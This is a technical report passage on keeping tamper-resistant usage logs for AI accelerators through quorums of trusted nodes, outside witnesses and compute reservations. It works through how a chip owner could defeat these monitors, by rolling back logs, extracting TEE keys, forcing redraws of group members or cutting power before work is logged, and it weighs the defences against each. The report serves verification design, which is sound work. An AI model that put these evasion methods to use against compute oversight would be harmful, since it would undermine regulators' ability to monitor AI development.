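If every node creates a new key when it starts, restarting a node removes it from the group. In a group of 21 with a quorum of 17, the owner can remove four members without stopping the group, but removing a fifth leaves too few for a quorum. Restarting all 21 erases every copy of the log positions, along with every key that could have signed a stale one. The accelerators that depend on the group then stop working. The owner has caused an outage in its own data center and cannot gain from it unless somebody later allows the chips to accept their old files.

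Cutting network cables has a similar effect, except that the group resumes when the owner reconnects them. An owner could also disconnect the entire site from the outside world. The group would keep running, but the verifier would receive nothing until the connection returned. The disconnection would not erase any entries, because the group would still hold the latest positions, but it would give the owner time to work on the hardware unobserved.

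### Starting a second group

The owner could form a second group from other accelerators and show the verifier whichever history it preferred, much as a cloud operator could do with enclaves. With Nimble's fixed identity, a verifier that knows the original group's identity can detect the substitution. The keys in the chips' fuses would also make it possible to publish a list that assigns each log to one chip and each chip to one group. The verifier would reject anything that did not match the list.

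Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, call attacks that use duplicate enclaves "instantiation attacks". They considered tying each program to particular machines, but cloud programs need to move when a machine fails or demand rises, so they tie only their own system's core database this way. This objection hardly applies to a usage log, which describes one chip and does not need to move.

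Programs that do move receive a lease, which is permission to run for a few seconds. The enclave checks its lease once a second and before it sends any data out. If another copy has taken over the lease, the older copy shuts down. Leases could also stop an accelerator from working after the group has removed it.

But Fernandez and colleagues rely on hardware monotonic counters to protect the database that holds the leases, and an accelerator without rewritable memory has none. They also assume that attackers avoid causing long outages, because outsiders would notice and the provider has service agreements to honor. An owner that runs its own AI models may have no such agreement.

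### Extracting keys from a few chips

Nimble's guarantee excludes physical attacks, but a verifier of usage logs can't ignore them, because the suspected party keeps the machines in its own building. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that broke the TEEs of server processors with cheap equipment.

| Attack | Processors affected | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers | under 50 euros | Access to protected data |
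| WireTap | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | at most $1,000 | Broke SGX's protection |
| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | under $1,000 | Extraction of secret keys |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says that the attack leaves no trace and that maintenance staff or government surveillance could provide a route to the machines. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment used in Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000.

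TEE.fail is the attack most directly relevant to AI accelerators. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With these keys, they could sign attestations for code that ran without any protection. They also used an attestation from a GPU in a different computer to pass Nvidia's checks while running AI workloads outside a TEE. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000.

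SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this type, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that AMD takes the same view. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel has ruled out a microcode update for current processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

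Some services that depend on TEEs have responded by checking that a machine is in a trusted data center, or by accepting only listed processors known to be in secure places. These measures work when the data center's operator is more trustworthy than a stranger with a server at home, but they don't help a verifier who suspects the operator.

The holder of a stolen server key can also cast more than one false vote, because the key can sign attestations for any number of fake nodes. If the group admitted every node with a valid attestation, the owner could fill it with software running outside protected hardware. The membership rules therefore have to allow only one node per physical chip, and the verifier needs a reliable list of the chips that exist.

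None of the three projects extracted a key from an accelerator. According to Gu and colleagues, the dense packaging of modern GPUs makes physical probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip. On this evidence, a node on the accelerator's own security processor is safer than one on the server's main processor. But Nvidia doesn't claim that its confidential mode resists sophisticated physical attacks either. An owner with 10,000 accelerators could ruin many of them while learning how to open one.

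FlexHEG's proposed enclosures would either show evidence of tampering or permanently disable the accelerator when somebody breaks in. Evidence may deter an owner who wants to stay undetected, but only as long as somebody inspects the enclosures. Stopping an owner who is willing to cheat openly would require the disabling mechanism.

### Choosing and replacing members

If the owner chooses the members, it can choose the chips it has broken into. With a quorum of 17, compromising 13 chips out of 10,000 would be enough. Random selection makes this much harder if the owner cannot predict or influence the draw.

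Suppose the owner has compromised 1 percent of the chips, or 100 of the 10,000. The probability that a random group of 21 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.19.

With a quorum of 11, one is enough to break safety, so about one draw in five gives the owner an unsafe group. An owner who can force new draws, for example by repeatedly crashing members, has an 88 percent chance of getting an unsafe group within 10 draws and a more than 99 percent chance within 22. A single unsafe group can do permanent damage, because the next group inherits its log positions.

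A larger quorum makes redrawing far less useful:

| Quorum | Compromised members that break safety | Chance per draw, 1% of chips compromised | Chance per draw, 10% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 19% | 89% |
| 14 | 7 | about 1 in a billion | 0.3% |
| 17 | 13 | less than 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 100 million |

With a quorum of 14 and 10 percent of chips compromised, an owner who forced one draw an hour would need about two weeks on average to succeed. With a quorum of 17, the chance of success per draw would reach 19 percent only if half the fleet were compromised.

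These figures hold only if each replacement draws a complete new group. If the group instead replaced failed members one at a time, as Signal's does, the owner could leave the compromised members running and keep crashing the others. Each replacement would have about a 1 percent chance of being another compromised chip, so the owner would have 13 compromised members after roughly 1,400 replacements, or about a day at one a minute. Nimble's rule that the new group shares no members with the old one would prevent this.

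Limiting the number of draws would also help. The owner could still force a draw by switching off members, but after a few draws the group could stop and wait for the verifier to investigate. The limit would have to allow for ordinary failures, so that a data center with unreliable power isn't stopped too often.

### Can the group keep up?

If 10,000 accelerators each add one log entry a minute, the group must handle 10,000 / 60 ≈ 167 appends a second. This is about 6 percent of the 2,600 a second that Nimble reached with Azure Table.

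If each chip appends one entry a second, the total load is 10,000 appends a second. This is almost four times Nimble's rate with Azure Table, but a fifth of the 50,000 it reached with storage in one machine's memory. Angel and colleagues note that Azure's cap of 20,000 storage records a second applies to each account. Four groups with separate accounts could therefore just about handle the load.

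Nimble's endorsers ran on server processors, but an accelerator's security processor is a small microcontroller that might sign much more slowly. Nobody appears to have published a test of a protocol like Nimble's on such a microcontroller.

Dividing the fleet into about 476 groups of 21 would reduce the work for each chip. Each group could protect the logs of 21 chips in another group, and a member would sign only 21 appends a minute. But the owner would have 476 groups to attack instead of one. If 1 percent of the chips were compromised, about 90 groups would contain at least one of them, and with a quorum of 11, all of those groups would be unsafe. A fleet divided into many groups should therefore use larger quorums.

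### Usage lost before the chip records it

Even with a sound group, the owner can hide the latest work by cutting the power just before the chip logs it. The owner could do this repeatedly, so the logging interval matters a good deal. Suppose, for example, that every restart takes five minutes and the owner always cuts the power just before the next entry.

| Time between entries | Share of time spent on unrecorded work |
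|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 1 minute | 17% |
| 1 second | 0.3% |

If entries were hourly, the owner could hide almost everything and lose little time to restarts, but if they came every second, the chip would spend nearly all its time restarting. Constant restarts would also look suspicious if each one had to leave an entry, though a verifier could only guess how much work was missing.

The chip can close the gap by committing each piece of work to the log before doing it:

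1. The chip appends an entry that reserves a fixed amount of computing, such as one minute's worth of operations.
2. It waits for a quorum to confirm the entry.
3. It starts work and subtracts each operation from the reserved amount.
4. Shortly before the amount runs out, it reserves the next one. If no confirmation arrives in time, it stops.

If the owner cuts the power halfway through, the log already counts the full minute. The chip can append a correction when it uses less than it reserved, but a sudden power cut loses the correction.

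The hardware for this could be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a design by Petrie for security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which count down a usage allowance as the chip runs. The remaining allowance could stay in volatile memory, since the group would already hold the reservation.

The slowest confirmations in Nimble's tests took about two seconds, so a chip that requested its next minute ten seconds early would not normally have to pause. After a power failure, the log would overcount an honest owner's computing by up to two minutes per chip, because it would include minutes that were reserved but never used. For 10,000 chips, that is at most 333 chip-hours, or 0.14 percent of a day's computing.

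### Starting again after every node has stopped

After a site-wide power failure, the restarted chips can't distinguish an ordinary outage from a rollback. Accepting their saved logs would be unsafe, but refusing them permanently would make 10,000 accelerators useless.

To recover safely, the chips should refuse work until someone outside the owner's control readmits them. This outsider would check each chip's attestation, compare the logs the owner presents with the latest log positions the outsider has received, and sign a list of the new group's keys. The chips' trusted code would need to include the outsider's public key, because otherwise the owner could sign the list itself.

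The data center then depends on the outsider, as Decentralized Thoughts warns. If the outsider signs a list for an old set of logs, the protection fails. If it takes an hour to respond, the data center loses 10,000 chip-hours. An outsider without recent log positions can still approve a restart, but it cannot tell whether entries are missing.

An internal group could handle routine restarts without the outsider, even while the site was disconnected. If each of the 10,000 chips restarted once a month, there would be about 14 restarts an hour, which a single outside server could easily handle. If the outsider has to store recent log positions for emergencies anyway, it could also use them to check routine restarts, and the internal group would be useful mainly when the outside connection failed.

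## Could outside verifiers form the group?

If a single outside party checked every restart, it could approve a stale log by itself, and the chips would stop whenever its server failed. Several outside parties, such as a regulator, the chip maker, a treaty partner and an independent technical body, could instead share the work as a quorum. The chips' owner could block messages to their nodes but could not restart, open or replace them.

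As in LCM, the parties that rely on the log would store its positions. Here the chip would also wait for their confirmation before working, so it could reject an old file immediately. The nodes would not need TEEs to stop the owner from tampering with them. A regulator could keep the positions on an ordinary disk in its own building, where they would survive a power cut at the data center.

### What an outside node stores and learns

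For each accelerator, a node needs the log's identifier, the number and hash of the latest entry, and the chip's signature. These typically take 32, 8, 32 and 64 bytes, or 136 bytes in total, so the records for a million accelerators would take up 136 megabytes. The owner keeps the entries themselves.

A hash conceals an entry only if nobody can guess what the entry contains. Suppose each entry consists of the previous hash and a usage figure from 0 to 100 percent. A node that knows the previous hash can try all 101 figures and see which one produces the new hash. The chip can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each entry, which the owner reveals only in an audit.

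The entry number can also reveal information. If the chip adds an entry every hour, busy or idle, the number shows only how long the chip has been running. But if each entry reserves a fixed amount of computing, as in the scheme that stops owners from hiding their latest work, the number is close to a running total of the chip's work. Message timing is revealing too. If 10,000 chips begin making reservations in the same minute, a large training run has probably started.

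Every chip could add one reservation and one correction each minute, even when idle, so that the number and timing of entries would not reveal what the chip was doing. The entries would still contain the true figures.

Combining the chips' records would hide more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that guarantee processors merge detailed measurements from many devices into a broad statement, such as that a training run stayed below a limit. Trusted code could similarly combine a whole site's log positions into one hash. The owner's ordinary software could not do this safely, because it could restore a chip's old position in the combined record while that chip was off.

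The owner may also worry that a verifier's equipment sends out more than hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data center. The verifier receives only the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them, to be checked in a secure facility. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that only hashes are sent.

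The verifier receives these hashes as the traffic passes, so restoring an old disk would not change them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an owner that had misreported 0.1 percent of its records. They have designed the device but not built it. It would record a site's traffic rather than the amount of computing each chip does, so it could support a usage log but not replace one.

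### Three ways to involve outsiders

Outsiders could run all the nodes. With four independent parties and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two parties, so the owner would need help from two of them to restore an old log. Any two parties could also halt the chips by refusing to answer, as could a failure of the site's outside connection.

In a mixed group, the owner runs some of the nodes. Ordinary servers run by the owner don't protect the verifier, because the owner can make them return any earlier position. Accelerators with intact trusted code do help, since the owner must also extract their keys, but a cautious verifier would still assume that the owner controls them.

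The third arrangement keeps the group inside the data center, while outsiders approve its members and any restart after a full outage. In the earlier group of 21 accelerators with a quorum of 17, the owner would need either keys from 13 members or enough outsiders willing to approve a restart from old logs. The outsiders could not stop a working group directly, but if they refused to approve replacements, the group would halt once five members had failed or restarted.

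| Arrangement | Who must collude to hide usage | Who can halt the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Four outside parties, quorum of three | Owner and two outsiders | Any two outsiders |
| Mixed group, two of three nodes from each of three blocs | Owner and both outside blocs | Any one bloc |
| Inside group of 21, quorum of 17, with three of four outsiders approving changes | Owner with keys from 13 members, or owner and two approvers | Any two approvers, but only after five members are lost |

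Approval must also require a majority of the approvers, because any two majorities overlap. If any two of four approvers were enough, one pair could approve one successor group while the other pair approved a different one.

### Nine nodes in three blocs

A plain majority works when nodes fail or cheat independently. Nodes that belong to one organization, or to organizations with a common interest, are likely to cheat together. Signal separates its groups by hardware and cloud provider, and CCF gives organizations votes. A quorum for usage logs also has to divide its nodes among parties with different interests.

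Suppose the owner, the chip maker and a foreign verifier each run three nodes, and the chip accepts answers from any five of the nine. The owner can restore an old log without help from anyone:

1. After entry 100, the owner blocks all messages to the verifier's nodes and one of the chip maker's. Its own three nodes and the chip maker's other two confirm every entry up to 500.
2. The owner cuts the power and restores the file that ends at entry 100.
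3. The owner lets the restarted chip reach only the owner's nodes and two of the verifier's. The owner's nodes falsely report 100. The verifier's nodes honestly report 100, the last entry they received.

The chip has five matching answers, so it accepts the old file. The verifier would know that its nodes had received nothing for 400 hours, but a network fault would look the same. An owner that wanted to erase only a few hours would cause only a short silence.

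If the chip requires two nodes from every bloc, at least two of the verifier's three nodes must confirm entry 500, and at least two must answer after the restart. At least one node therefore does both and reports 500. The same is true of the chip maker's nodes, so to roll back the state, the owner needs both other blocs to cooperate, or at least one stolen key from each.

| Rule | Compromised nodes before safety fails | Blocs needed to forge a stale answer | Blocs needed to halt the chips | Nodes that can be down |
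|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 9 | 1 | One | Two | Any 4 |
| Any 6 of 9 | 3 | One | Two | Any 3 |
| Any 7 of 9 | 5 | Two | One | Any 2 |
| Any 8 of 9 | 7 | Three | One | Any 1 |
| Two from each bloc | 3, one in each bloc | Three | One | One in each bloc |

A rollback needs the owner, who supplies the old file and controls the chip's network connection, so only four of the seven possible coalitions among the three blocs are relevant to forgery: the owner alone, the owner with either of the others, and all three together. All four can forge a stale answer if any five of the nine nodes form a quorum, but only the coalition of all three can if the quorum requires two nodes from each bloc.

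The result for blocking is the reverse. If any five of the nine members make a quorum, a coalition needs at least two blocs to halt the chips by refusing to answer, so four of the seven possible coalitions can do it. If a quorum needs two members from each bloc, all seven can, because one bloc's refusal is enough.

Requiring any eight nodes gives the same protection against colluding blocs as requiring two from each bloc, but the chips stop when any two nodes are down. The bloc rule tolerates three failures if they are in different blocs. Requiring any six nodes takes as many signatures as the bloc rule, but the owner can defeat it alone by using its own three nodes in two quorums.

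### Avoiding a veto

With only two outside blocs, a rule can protect the log from the owner only by giving at least one of them a veto. If neither has a veto, the group can record entry 500 without the verifier and check a restart without the chip maker. Only the owner's nodes need to take part in both steps, so the owner can restore entry 100.

Adding outside blocs solves this. ROTE's formula, *n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1, also works if each bloc counts as one node. To tolerate one bloc that colludes with the owner and one that doesn't answer, the group needs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 outside blocs. The chip would require answers from two of the three nodes in each of any three blocs. Any two such quorums share two blocs, so the owner could roll back the state only if both colluded. The chips would halt only if two blocs failed to answer.

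This arrangement needs 12 outside nodes, but finding four independent blocs may be harder than running the servers. Two allied governments might act together, and one government might be able to compel both the owner and a chip maker in its territory. The chip maker also has a commercial reason to keep the owner, a large customer, satisfied.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers another way to soften a veto, which is to give chips a minimal set of rules that nobody can revoke and that let them run at reduced speed. If chips could run at 10 percent speed without confirmation, a refusal would take away 90 percent of the owner's computing instead of all of it. However, the owner could then hide up to 10 percent of its capacity by staying in this mode. According to the paper, a flaw in the permanent rules might also be impossible to fix without the owner's cooperation.

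### Witnesses for public logs

Groups of outside parties already check transparency logs, which are public, append-only lists of items such as website certificates or software releases. A log's operator could mount a forking attack by showing different users different histories. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a diverse group of witnesses sign each statement before any client accepts it. A client can check the signatures without contacting the witnesses, so the protection still works if an attacker controls the client's internet connection.

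*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a version in which witnesses never need to communicate with one another, but can still prevent forks rather than only detect them later. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies what each witness does:

1. The log sends its latest checkpoint, a signed statement of its size and root hash. It also sends the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed and a short proof that the new log extends the old one.
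2. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the stated old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it has on record.
3. The witness verifies the proof, which consists of at most 63 hashes, however long the log is.
4. It saves the new checkpoint and returns a signature with a timestamp.

A witness needs to keep only the latest checkpoint of each log, but it must compare the sizes and save the new checkpoint in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass the check, and the smaller checkpoint could overwrite the larger one, rolling back the witness's own record.

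With some additions to the chip's code, this protocol could detect an old usage log. If the chip restarted from entry 100, it would add an entry 101 containing a nonce and send it to the witnesses to sign. A witness that had signed entry 500 would refuse. Witnesses that had missed the later entries might still sign, so the chip would need a quorum rule like those above.

Witnesses do not check whether entries are true. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness for a log of firmware releases cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate, so other parties have to inspect the contents. For usage logs, auditors with access to the entries would have to do this.

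The same article reports 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source machines that volunteers around the world look after. But it counts Google's TrustFabric team, which operates the system, as the only "reputational unit" behind them, so the bloc rule would put all 15 in one bloc.

Sigsum, an open-source transparency-log project, has a similar problem. Each user's software follows a policy that lists accepted logs and witnesses and sets how many witnesses must sign. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first built-in policy for production use, which has three witnesses run by three companies. The companies share a parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. A released policy should never change, so a policy with a better selection of witnesses will get a new name. An accelerator's trusted code could contain its policy in the same way, and remote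 attestation would then reveal whether someone had substituted a different policy.

Policies can also contain subtler mistakes. Giulio's *Policies and web-friendly format* gives an exploratory example in which a log needs signatures either from two of three X witnesses and any one of the Y witnesses, or from the single Z witness. This is close to a bloc rule, but the Z alternative would let a log show one history to X and Y and another to Z, and obtain valid signatures for both even if every witness was honest. A rule for usage logs could not offer such an alternative, because every pair of permitted quorums has to overlap.

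Other organizations run witnesses mainly for testing. Google offers development and staging witnesses and says its production witness is still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says that bugs are likely and that no system pages staff when the witness fails. Log operators apply to join shared lists, which the Geomys witness updates every 15 minutes. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* says its testing witness will be supported until December 2029 but is limited to 10 requests a second. If 10,000 accelerators each sent one entry a minute, they would send about 167 a second.

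Google's Chrome team is preparing a much larger system for website certificates. In *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, DeBlasio (2026) says a standalone certificate will need signatures from its issuer and from a mirror, run by a different organization, that stores a full copy of the issuer's log. Few organizations have had a reason to run public logs voluntarily, so the team will initially expect each issuer to run a mirror that all the others can use. A treaty could similarly make running nodes a condition of membership.

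Chrome's rule would not be enough for a usage log. An owner could have one mirror confirm entry 500 and, after a restart, ask a different mirror that has received nothing since entry 100. Chrome's rule aims to make certificates visible, and independent monitors can compare the mirrors' copies.

*Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) sets a target of at least 99 percent uptime over 30 days, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime. A verifier with one node at that level could stop the chips for that long. If it had three nodes that failed independently and the chip needed two, the expected downtime would be about 13 minutes a month. If the chip needed three such blocs, it would be about 39 minutes. Chrome planned to begin accepting test operators in July 2026 and to move to production in 2027, so its system does not yet provide evidence on whether competing organizations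 will run reliable nodes for one another.

### Distance and isolated sites

Outside nodes may be on other continents, but the delay would not hold up a chip that reserves its computing a few seconds early. Witness networks that collect entries into batches can be slower. *Witnessing for high-traffic log* describes a log that publishes a stable checkpoint every five minutes so that several witnesses sign the same one. A chip that depended on this log would need to reserve its computing more than five minutes in advance.

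*CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for protected virtual machines, groups changes into periods called epochs and confirms each one with an external counter service. Users can make new changes wait until the service has confirmed the current epoch, which limits the loss from a crash to one epoch, or let work continue during confirmation and risk losing two. With reservations, a usage log would overcount the unconfirmed work after a crash instead of losing it.

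Longer reservations would let chips keep running through longer network failures. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes licensing AI agents through hardware, says a chip must never have to contact the governing body while a model is running. Its chips would receive a signed license for a set period and measure their own use. A quorum that approved one minute at a time would violate this principle, while daily reservations would largely satisfy it. But after a power failure, 10,000 chips with one-day reservations could overcount their computing by up to 480,000 chip-hours, compared with 333 for one-minute reservations.

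Some owners keep their most sensitive systems off the internet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests sending licenses to such sites through data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. But an outside counter group needs to receive new log positions, so some data would also have to leave the site. Sigsum's tools let an offline machine sign an entry for another machine to submit later, and a courier could carry signed log positions out in the same way. If the courier made one trip a day, however, a restarted chip might wait a day for the group's answer.

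An inside group would therefore suit an isolated site better, and the courier would only take positions to the outsiders periodically. Inspectors could also collect them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as deployable now but notes that they are labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. If inspectors visited monthly, an owner that destroyed the inside group could leave the outsiders with positions up to a month old.

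### National-security objections

A foreign verifier with a veto could halt another country's accelerators during a crisis. A government might refuse this even if the messages revealed nothing, and might also fear that the equipment contained a backdoor. The verifier, in turn, might fear that the owner's government had tampered with the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concludes that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

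*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements through hardware, covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns. Those concerns could decide whether anyone agrees to a quorum with a foreign veto. An inside group with outside approval may be easier to accept because outsiders cannot stop it immediately, but it relies more on the physical security of the owner's chips.

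### Where AI verification proposals store their records

Proposals for verifying AI computing mostly keep records on or near the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* summarizes a 2023 design by Yonadav Shavit in which the hardware takes snapshots of an accelerator's memory at random times and securely stores their hashes. In an audit, the developer supplies the full snapshots and the code and data that explain how one led to the next.

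The flexHEG design assumes local storage. Its guarantee processor would have enough nonvolatile memory for months of logs, plus a smaller secure memory to detect changes to the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also assumes local storage, and suggests counters in flash memory or a row of fuses that the chip burns one at a time. These designs would not need a quorum if the secure memory survived power cuts, lasted long enough and resisted tampering by the owner.

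In one part of flexHEG, accelerators store one another's counts. To measure how much computing went into a result, each guarantee processor keeps a table of the operations performed by every accelerator that contributed data, and updates an entry when it receives a higher count. The table would take about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators. It resembles ROTE's group table, but accelerators don't use it to recover their earlier counts. A restarted accelerator takes a new identity and begins again at zero.

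FlexHEG's closest equivalent to a quorum of outsiders is its procedure for changing a chip's rules. The chip accepts new code only if *k* of *n* authorized parties have signed it. The sample code counts valid signatures from different parties until it reaches *k*, so it treats all parties alike. The proposal allows more complex rules, which could include requiring signatures from every bloc.

*Resourced Authority* argues that whoever holds the key for signing licenses is in effect the governing body. It suggests dividing the key among representatives of the affected parties, or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent. In a counter group, the same reasoning applies to the keys that confirm log positions and the keys that approve new members.

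*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) comes closer to using other hardware as a witness. It describes a public log of hardware benchmarks in which a second device repeats a test and signs the result only if its output matches exactly. A producer could then show two different histories only if the devices colluded. The method requires a result that another device can reproduce, and a second accelerator cannot reproduce the first one's working hours.

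No published work appears to propose or test a quorum, inside or outside a data center, that stores accelerators' counters and checks them after a restart. The protocols and the witness networks exist separately, so estimates of how they would work together have to be based on systems built for other purposes.

### US chip-security legislation

The proposed Chip Security Act is the US bill most relevant to this kind of hardware, but it deals with smuggling rather than usage. Amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would require covered chips to support location verification before export, starting within a year of the law taking effect. The location provision does not mention usage logs or counters.

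Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported in March that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the chip security bill. By July 15, the Senate was expected to add it to the annual defense bill, according to Senator Banks's office in *Tech* (2026), but the outcome was still uncertain.

The dispute over the Chip Security Act shows how people might react to a counter group. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks could make chips less secure. Supporters reply that the bill requires no kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's capability or functionality.

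A chip that stops when its quorum withholds a response would probably fall under that clause, so the act could not be used to require such a chip. The quoted wording means only that the act does not require such mechanisms, although CAIS Action Fund says the act forbids them. Under that wording, a chip maker could still offer a counter group voluntarily, and a later law or treaty could require one.
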